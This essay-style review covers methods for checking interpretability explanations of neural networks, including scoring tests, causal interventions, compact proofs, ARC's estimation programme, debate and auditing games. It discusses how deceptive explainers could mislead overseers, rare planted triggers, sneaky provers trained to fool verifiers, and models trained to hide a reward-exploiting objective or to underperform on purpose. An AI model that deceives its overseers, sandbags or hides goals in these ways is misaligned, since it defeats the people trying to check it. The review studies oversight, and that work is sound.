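A scorer can also get the right answers from the layout of the test, without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, where a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, cuts most of its activating passages so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. With activating and non-activating passages weighted equally, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

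Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. Under a different assumption about where they fell, the rule got 88.0%, and its lead was no longer reliable. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the label can match or beat it.

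The remedy is to score each feature again using another feature's label. Chen did this on ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the clue about position. One scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones. The labels therefore contain real information, and this comparison measures it better than the raw score does.

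Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. Average scores were fairly steady. But when they drew a new random set of passages from the same corpus, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. In one small model, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores also changed a good deal when the researchers only reworded a label, so they partly measure phrasing. To find out whether a particular label is reliable, a developer would have to score it on many draws of passages.

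### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Averages over many features are steadier than scores for single features, but they can be high even for a network with nothing worth explaining. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had Llama-3.1-70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The trained and randomized models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models.

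The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network scrambles the word "Paris" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris" and an explainer can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token with fresh random noise, so that no word looked the same twice, the scores fell almost to chance. A high score is therefore evidence that a label fits its feature, but not that the network learned anything by training or that the feature affects what the network does.

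To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that fires only on "Paris" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to stay lower. The researchers call this measure preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

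Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In work by Anthropic on single-layer networks, automatic scores distinguished the two. In a study of chess-playing models, autoencoders extracted much more structure from the trained ones. A chess concept such as a fork isn't tied to any one symbol in the input, so a random network can't detect it just by responding to individual symbols.

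A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, which is the pattern it adds when it rebuilds the activations, and a rule for when it is active. The study fixed either the directions or the rules at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. In a test of editing facts in the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

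The restricted autoencoders still learned something, so this is less damning than it sounds. One restriction, for example, kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough for a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Still, if an autoencoder this restricted does nearly as well as a normal one, these scores can't show that the normal one has found the right parts to explain.

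### Trying to prove a label wrong

A tester can look for mistakes deliberately instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random passage. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL, all of which scored at least 0.8.

A label can be wrong in two ways, and each needs its own search. To find things the label covers but the neuron ignores, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find things the neuron responds to but the label omits, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

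The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels. Only 50% of the inputs they fired on fitted those labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with better results on the harder test (the correlation was −0.1), though all the scores fell in a narrow range, which would make any relationship look weaker.

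Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only the neuron's strong activations scored lower for missing the weak ones. This threshold is strict, and someone who cares only about strong activations could reasonably set a higher one. The method also relies on GPT-3.5 to decide what a label covers, which can be unclear even to a person. For example, the researchers ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. They suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, since a program has a definite meaning.

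Three years later, Goodfire's agents also wrote text to activate neurons, with better results. Such tests are most convincing when the explainer doesn't choose the text, because an explainer that writes its own examples can avoid those that might not fit its explanation.

### Swapping activations

All these tests examine what a part of the network responds to. To find out whether the network uses that part in the way an explanation implies, a researcher has to intervene. The main tool is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that starts from a precise hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as running a model on one input, the base, while setting chosen parts to the values they would have on another input, the source.

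Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the example of a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose the explanation is that one part of the network holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 1, 3, 5, for which the network answers 9. The source input is 4, 5, 6, for which it answers 15. The researcher runs the network on the base input and overwrites the part's activation with its value from the source run. Different explanations imply different answers:

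| What the part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first and second numbers | (4 + 5) + 5 = 14 |
| Sum of the second and third numbers | 1 + (5 + 6) = 12 |
| Second number only | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

An answer of 14 supports the explanation and counts against the three rivals. But one swap can't distinguish every pair of rivals. If the part held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, the same as if it held the sum of the second and third. The researcher therefore repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and reports the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

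No language model has to grade the result, because the network's answer either matches the prediction or doesn't. But a successful test supports the explanation only for the inputs tested. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper searched 1,000 examples for the largest subset in which every swap worked, and accepted the explanation only for that subset.

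Huang and colleagues used the same test on GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran several such tasks, swapping the activations of groups of neurons that GPT-4 had linked to a concept such as numbers or places. On most tasks, swapping these groups had about as much effect as swapping neurons picked at random.

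The labels failed partly because no single neuron carried a concept. Huang and colleagues never found a neuron that changed the model's answer in the predicted way when swapped alone, so even a perfect label would have failed a test on one neuron. But a different way of choosing groups of neurons worked much better, so this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept, the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. GPT-4's labels had missed these neurons.

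### When the translation does the work

If a concept is spread over many neurons, researchers can't just overwrite one of them. Instead, they usually train a function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, a few of which are supposed to hold the concept. They swap those numbers and convert the list back into activations.

The researcher now has to choose how complicated the map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on that complexity, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They also showed this in practice with the Mary-and-John task, in which the model has to work out who receives the drink. With a powerful map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy even though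 they can't do the task, so the structure evidently came from the map and not the language model.

With a simple map that can only rotate the activations, only the trained model came close to a perfect match. Simple maps are therefore much safer, but they miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be. Christiano and colleagues had warned in 2021 about the same freedom to invent structure. An explainer with a motive to mislead could use this freedom on purpose, so people checking its work would have to limit the map themselves before seeing which explanation it supports.

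### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one step of an explanation. Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests all the steps together. Any explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to some parts of the network. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation with one from a randomly chosen input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct, then measures how well the network still performs.

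Suppose a network reads three digits and answers "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. The explanation is that part A checks the first digit, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing useful. Take the input 5, 1, 7, for which the right answer is "yes":

1. Part A can take its activation from the input 8, 0, 4, since the first digit is above 3 in both.
2. Part B can take its activation from 2, 3, 9, since the second digit is 3 or less in both.
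3. Part C can take its activation from any input at all.

If the explanation is right, the network will still answer "yes". If it had wrongly said that part A checks whether the first digit is odd, the test could take A's activation from 3, 0, 4, and the answer would change to "no". Over many inputs, performance would fall and expose the mistake.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether brackets are balanced. A score of 100% means that scrubbing does no harm to the network's performance, and 0% means that the network does as badly as it would on shuffled answers. The group's explanations scored between 72% and 88%, with the most detailed one scoring lowest. On another small network, which continues sequences it has seen earlier in the text, a simple explanation scored only 35%. After the researchers added several details, it scored 86%.

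Nobody knows how high such a number has to be for an explanation to be good enough. At 72%, the bracket network's predictions were worse than if it had given every sequence the same probability of being balanced. One of the method's inventors later admitted to being confused about what the percentages mean. Redwood Research gave up interpretability partly because of the low scores, but other researchers have since used the method to confirm explanations of tiny networks that do modular arithmetic.

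A false explanation can even score 100%. Suppose part A in the digit network checks whether the first digit is above 6, but the explanation still says "above 3". When the second digit is 3 or less, the network wrongly answers "no" for first digits of 4, 5 and 6, and correctly answers "yes" for 7, 8 and 9. Scrubbing shuffles A's activations among these six digits, so the network is now right half the time on each of them. If the digits are equally common, its average performance is unchanged. Looking at each input separately would reveal the change, so researchers shouldn't report only the average.

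The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every odd first digit in the test set were above 3 and every even one were 3 or below, "odd" and "above 3" would get the same score.

### A trigger that almost never occurs

For safety, the most important gap in these tests may be behaviour that is very rare. Suppose a neuron has an accurate label but also responds to a second trigger, which occurs once in every 100 million tokens. If the occurrences are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in N tokens is

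1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−N / 100,000,000)

| Tokens tested | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 63% |
| 300 million | 95% |

If a deployed model processed a trillion tokens of similar text, the trigger would appear about 10,000 times, and anyone who knew the trigger could type it whenever they liked.

A test that contains the trigger only once isn't enough either, because one wrong prediction among 300 million has almost no effect on a correlation, and the label would keep its high score. The tester has to look at individual mistakes. The search that Huang and colleagues ran has an advantage over ordinary scoring here, because they just had to run the subject model over the text and record where the neuron fired. A language model then judged only those places. A corpus of 10 billion tokens, the size that Goodfire used, would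 contain the trigger about 100 times.

But searching a corpus can find a trigger only if the corpus contains it. Of the tests described here, only writing new inputs can search for a trigger that nobody has recorded. This test works best for finding false claims in a label, because testers use the label to decide what to write. If the label is "place names", a tester will naturally try villages and rivers, and has no reason to try the one phrase that sets off the second response. An agent could do better by gradually changing text that produces a weak activation to see what makes it stronger, but this helps only if something close to the trigger produces a weak response.

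Interventions can reveal part of the answer without the trigger. A researcher can increase the neuron's activation on ordinary text, which may expose an effect that the label doesn't account for. But the effect could also depend on other parts of the model that only the real trigger activates. Causal scrubbing mixes activations from different inputs, so it can produce internal activations that no single input in the data ever produced. But those inputs all come from the data, so if the data doesn't contain the trigger, scrubbing could set off the second response only by luck.

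If the explainer works from a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder may miss a rare feature, leaving no label to test. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features of varying frequency and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. The best found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Even the rarest features were active about once in 300,000 samples, hundreds of times as often as the trigger in the calculation above.

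### What is left to trust

Each test removes the need to trust the explainer's word about the claims it checks, but people still have to trust the materials of the test:

| Test | Data | Scorer | Choice of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | The text contains the triggers that matter, and its layout gives nothing away | A model has to apply the label correctly, and do worse with a wrong label | The neuron or feature plays a real part in the network |
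| Predicting which inputs activate a part | The same, and the non-activating passages are hard enough to tell apart | The same, and rewording the label doesn't change the score | The same |
| Writing inputs that activate a part | The writer tries cases outside the explainer's own guess | A model or person has to decide what the label covers | The same |
| Interchange intervention | The pairs of inputs separate rival explanations | None, if the answer is simply right or wrong | The chosen parts hold the concept, and the map is too simple to invent it |
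| Causal scrubbing | Properties that matter don't always occur together | No model, but people have to decide what score is high enough and look beyond the average | Somebody has matched each step of the explanation to the right part |

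## Can proofs and adversarial games replace trust in the explainer?

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. People can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Researchers have proved facts about trained networks, but mostly about tiny ones, because proofs about larger networks quickly become too long or too weak to be useful. Games between models provide less certainty than a proof. In these games, a second model looks for errors in the first one's claims, and a judge who may be less capable than both decides which is right.

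### Why a proof needs no trusted author

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called its kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in Lean, because the kernel will reject it and the model will have to try again. The kernel would also reject a false proof written to deceive people.

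But the kernel only checks the statement as written, which may not mean what people think it means. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Lean certifies that the kernel accepts the result and that it contains no placeholders, such as the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Lean can't certify everything that makes the translation equivalent to the original, so a judge has to check the rest.

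Suppose a developer asks an explainer to prove that a network never prints a certain password. The explainer might give a valid proof that covers only inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, when the network accepts 100,000. Noticing this limit is much easier than following the proof, but someone has to read the theorem's statement. Someone also has to check that the weights in the theorem are the ones the company released.

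### Proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The simplest way to prove this is to run the network on every input. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, which a computer can manage. Each extra number multiplies the total by 64, so sequences of ten numbers would need about 10¹⁸ runs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. People also learn very little from brute force. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this objection to an earlier study of networks that do modular arithmetic, which described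 part of the mechanism by listing its response to every input.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

Their proofs have two parts: a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy of any network of this design is at least that number. If a researcher misunderstands the mechanism, the program might output a uselessly low number, but the guarantee would still hold. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general way to assess mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them. The explanation could therefore come from a model that nobody trusts.

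Because the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four numbers, the researchers could prove that a network that gets certain simple sequences right must also get more varied ones right. To cover the sequence 7, 23, 50, 12, for example, they only had to check sequences made from the largest number (50), the last number (12) and copies of at most one other, such as 7, 7, 50, 12 and 23, 23, 50, 12. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

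The shortest proofs also use the fact that the head pays little attention to numbers much smaller than the largest. Instead of checking these small numbers one by one, the researchers calculated a worst case for the whole group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
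| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding part of the mechanism reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using more of the mechanism reduced the computation by another factor of 16 but lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the explanation more closely matched what the network does.

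A guarantee about average accuracy is much weaker than a guarantee of safety. The 95.3% bound allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, so the proof cannot rule out that someone trained the network to fail on one chosen sequence.

### Small errors that add up

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees partly because they treat the parts of a network separately. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms that depend on the same token. For token A the terms are 10 and 0, and for token B they are 0 and 10, so the sum is always 10. A researcher who minimizes each term separately gets a total of 0, because one minimum comes from token B and the other from token A. If the researcher knows that the second term depends almost entirely on this token, they can minimize the two terms together, which recovers most of the loss. In Gross and colleagues' shortest type of proof, this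 raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

They found no such trick for their main obstacle. The model's attention from one number to another depends on a product of four matrices, and this product is close to a single simple pattern. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error, but the researchers wanted to avoid the computation needed to multiply the matrices out. They simplified each matrix separately instead, which meant assuming that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

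The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit grows from one layer to the next:

error limit after this layer = K × (error limit after the previous layer) + new error

Here K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. In a real network the errors often partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without showing why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. Causal scrubbing is far less strict, because it replaces the unexplained parts with random values from the data instead of the worst possible ones.

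Later work has made the proofs more useful as a check on explanations. Researchers had twice claimed to understand networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both accounts had missed much of the internal structure. A fuller explanation led to good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. The proof's failures were also informative, because many of the networks for which it failed turned out not to work as the explanation described.

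*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms for finding circuits with formal guarantees. Algorithms such as ACDC compare a circuit with the full model on a sample of prompts, whereas these prove that the two agree on every input within a continuous region, for example every slightly altered version of one image. The region contains infinitely many inputs, but they are all close together, and a trigger could lie outside it.

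Until recently, people had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single set of features. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Features that act on the same neuron cause much of the error. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap helped, but it then rebuilt activations less accurately.

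### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which published the 2021 report about the diamond, wants to avoid the worst-case assumption altogether. Its researchers try to use a network's weights to estimate what it does, without proving that the estimate is right. They treat parts of the calculation as unrelated unless an explanation gives a reason to think they are related.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds in one case in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. But the conditions may have a common cause. If something makes all three hold together once in ten million cases, the estimate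 is too low by a factor of 100 billion, so a good explanation would have to include that cause.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is made without assuming that untried inputs resemble the ones already tried. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and structural analysis suggests an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 of those inputs and outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it had a structural reason to expect more. This caution is sensible for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people are likely to try.

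The group's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes such estimates as good as sampling for the same computation:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the outputs), in the time of about 1/ε² runs

For ε = 0.01, that is the time needed to run the network 10,000 times. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the full version of the conjecture requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

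These explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. People would rely on an algorithm to compute a number from the explanation, such as the probability of a catastrophe, without learning how the network works. This would avoid the human reading that slows down other interpretability methods, but it also creates a weakness that proofs don't have. An omission in the explanation only weakens a proof's guarantee, whereas it can make an estimate wrong. A deceptive explainer could omit a common cause like the one in the example above.

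### What ARC has achieved

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, present ARC's best result so far. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and random inputs. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average activation of each neuron in the next layer, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It repeats this for each layer up to the output, without running the network.

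Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the algorithm's speedup over sampling grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N were a million, such an event would occur once in 100 million inputs, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

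But these networks are untrained. The algorithm works because activations in a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve. Training can create specific departures from that curve that matter a great deal, such as a planted trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a mathematical induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

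Even small trained networks show how much harder trained networks are to understand than random ones. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and ARC has failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Hilton would consider just matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough. In June 2026, ARC opened the easier problem of random networks to outsiders, with at least $100,000 in prizes (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

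In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving the group's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour that training produces, which the director considers less likely than not. The 2021 counterexample about gradient descent and science concerned much the same question. Now, though, there are results that could settle it, and the director thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well know within a year.

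### Stating what to prove

Language models have become very good at writing proofs, and in 2026 they produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics. They can also translate human proofs into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had expected this to take several years for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to SiliconANGLE, an internal Anthropic model did it in 11 days, with a few dozen agents proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

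Models have also started to prove theorems about neural networks. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol derived theorems about what attention heads can compute, and Lean checked them. The theorems concern a type of network, not what any particular model learned. The researchers still spent considerable effort stating the question precisely before the model started, and they tidied up the Lean code afterwards.

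This supports the labour claim. If the obstacle is a shortage of people to write a separate proof for each network, models can probably write the proofs. But a better prover can't find a short proof where none exists, so the problem of accumulating errors may remain.

Models also can't yet specify what to prove. Unlike "outputs the largest of four numbers", "has no hidden goal" has no agreed exact definition. A developer could prove that a model never outputs any string on a forbidden list, but a model with a hidden goal could do harm with other strings. A developer could also have a second model classify outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and try to prove that it almost never labels one catastrophic. That statement is exact because the second model is a mathematical function. But the proof would be only as good as the classifier, and ARC points out that a model smarter than its classifier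 could find ways to fool it.

The statement also has to specify the inputs. Covering all possible inputs would be ideal, but the statement may then be false, since almost any model misbehaves on some strange text. A proof for typical inputs requires a mathematical description of what people type into a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests estimating that description from examples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. The post calls finding a precise target for good behaviour the most neglected part of ARC's plan. ARC would also like to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but the post says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

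If a model helps write the formal statement, people have to check that the statement matches what they meant. For the four-number task, this takes a minute. But a definition of "hidden goal" that refers to a network's internals could run to many pages, and a subtle mistake in it would make even a valid proof useless.

### Debate

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't need a formal statement. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending it.

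Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. A person who asks a chatbot for an explanation is in much the same position as that judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments with human and model judges. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than under debate. Human judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have pointed out.

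More recent results depend heavily on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), watching a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the gain is only just significant. If debate does make weaker judges less accurate, that is a problem for the bootstrapping argument, because the trusted judge may well be a weaker model.

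*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format less adversarial than debate, in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did about 3% worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed answer easier to check than a clever argument between opponents. But two models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

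Debate can also become less effective as models grow more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that measured four kinds of oversight game at different gaps in ability between the overseer and its opponent. Debate worked best for a given gap, but the overseer's success rate fell in all four games as the opponent grew stronger.

### Training a prover against a verifier

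A second kind of game trains a model to write answers that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it on school mathematics problems with known answers. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
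3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier harder examples for the next round.

During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check solutions also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the training had used only the small verifier. The method therefore makes honest solutions easier to check, but it also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, and a reader needs to know which prover wrote a solution.

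Training one model to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check can make them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The solver stays unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The paper reports that solutions became easier to read, but it didn't test this with people. The same division could suit interpretability, where a strong explainer's account of a circuit might be correct but too complicated for anyone to follow.

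### A flaw too long for the judge to follow

A good opponent can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent knows which one. The opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge only has to examine a single step.

This fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. A dishonest debater could deliberately hide a mistake in a long argument whose steps all look reasonable, and a judge who checked a few steps at random would almost certainly miss it. If the judge instead rejected every argument in which the opponent couldn't find a mistake, honest long arguments would lose too. Formal proofs avoid the problem because the kernel checks all million steps, but most claims about a model's goals don't come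 in that form.

A single step can also be too hard for the judge. If the step depends on a concept the judge doesn't know, the debaters must first teach that concept, and a dishonest debater can teach it wrongly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, some versions of debate have mathematical guarantees against dishonest models, but the human's role in them is different from deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

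### Games about a model's internals

Compact proofs and ARC's estimates directly concern the internals of networks, but only very small or untrained ones. In the debate and prover–verifier experiments described above, models defended answers to questions or solutions to problems rather than claims about a network's internals. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders pair two models on a subject model's activations, but training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so neither is rewarded for exposing the other's false claims.

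Debate could work better on labels and circuits than on ordinary questions, because the judge can settle many of the disputes by running the subject model. If one explainer labels a neuron "place names" and its opponent says the neuron also fires on surnames, the judge can run the model on some surnames. A weak judge can read that result as well as a strong one. The opponent would also have a reason to try inputs that the first explainer avoided.

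Prover–verifier training needs correct answers, and for model internals these exist mainly where researchers built the mechanism into the network. Researchers could train a verifier on networks like those in InterpBench, where every circuit is known, but they would then have to test whether its judgement carries over to ordinary models. It may not, since Gemini did well on InterpBench circuits but badly on Llama's arithmetic.

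A claim that a model has no hidden goal is the hardest to debate. The opponent can win quickly by producing an input that reveals the goal. If it finds no such input, the judge still doesn't know whether the model has no hidden goal or the opponent missed it. The judge then has to estimate how often an opponent of that ability would find a hidden goal if there were one.

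## Do model interpreters find hidden behaviour when it is there?

An audit that finds no hidden goal is reassuring only if the auditor would probably have found one had it existed. Researchers estimate that probability with auditing games, in which they plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether auditors can find it. Auditors have found many planted behaviours, though more often by questioning the model than by reading its internals. Their success also depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, so it is hard to say how well they would detect one that nobody planted.

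### Attackers and auditors

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed automating such audits in 2021. *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* (Chan, 2024) restates his idea. An attacker receives a specification of how a model should behave and produces a model that violates it, and an auditor then has to find the violation. Hubinger thought even failure would be useful, because it would identify a concrete kind of flaw that nobody could build an auditor to discover. One reader objected that researchers could always blame a failure on the weakness of current models and expect the next ones to succeed. Defenders of the bootstrapping argument could make the same excuse, which is a good reason to measure success rates on a fixed set of planted behaviours.

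In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game with four human teams. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was graded, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it, as *AuditBench* recounts. The team that failed could only question the model, while the others could also examine its internals and its training data. The extra access seems to have helped, but the game can't separate the effect of the internals from that of the data. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and questioning alone wasn't enough.

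Human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced them with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent, the investigator, could chat with the subject model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. On the model from the human game, a single run of the investigator succeeded 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the rate rose to 42%.

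If the runs succeeded independently, just five of them would contain at least one right answer about half the time:

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

The combined rate is lower than that, even with many runs. Either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons, or the agent that combined their answers often couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Running more copies of an explainer doesn't solve either problem.

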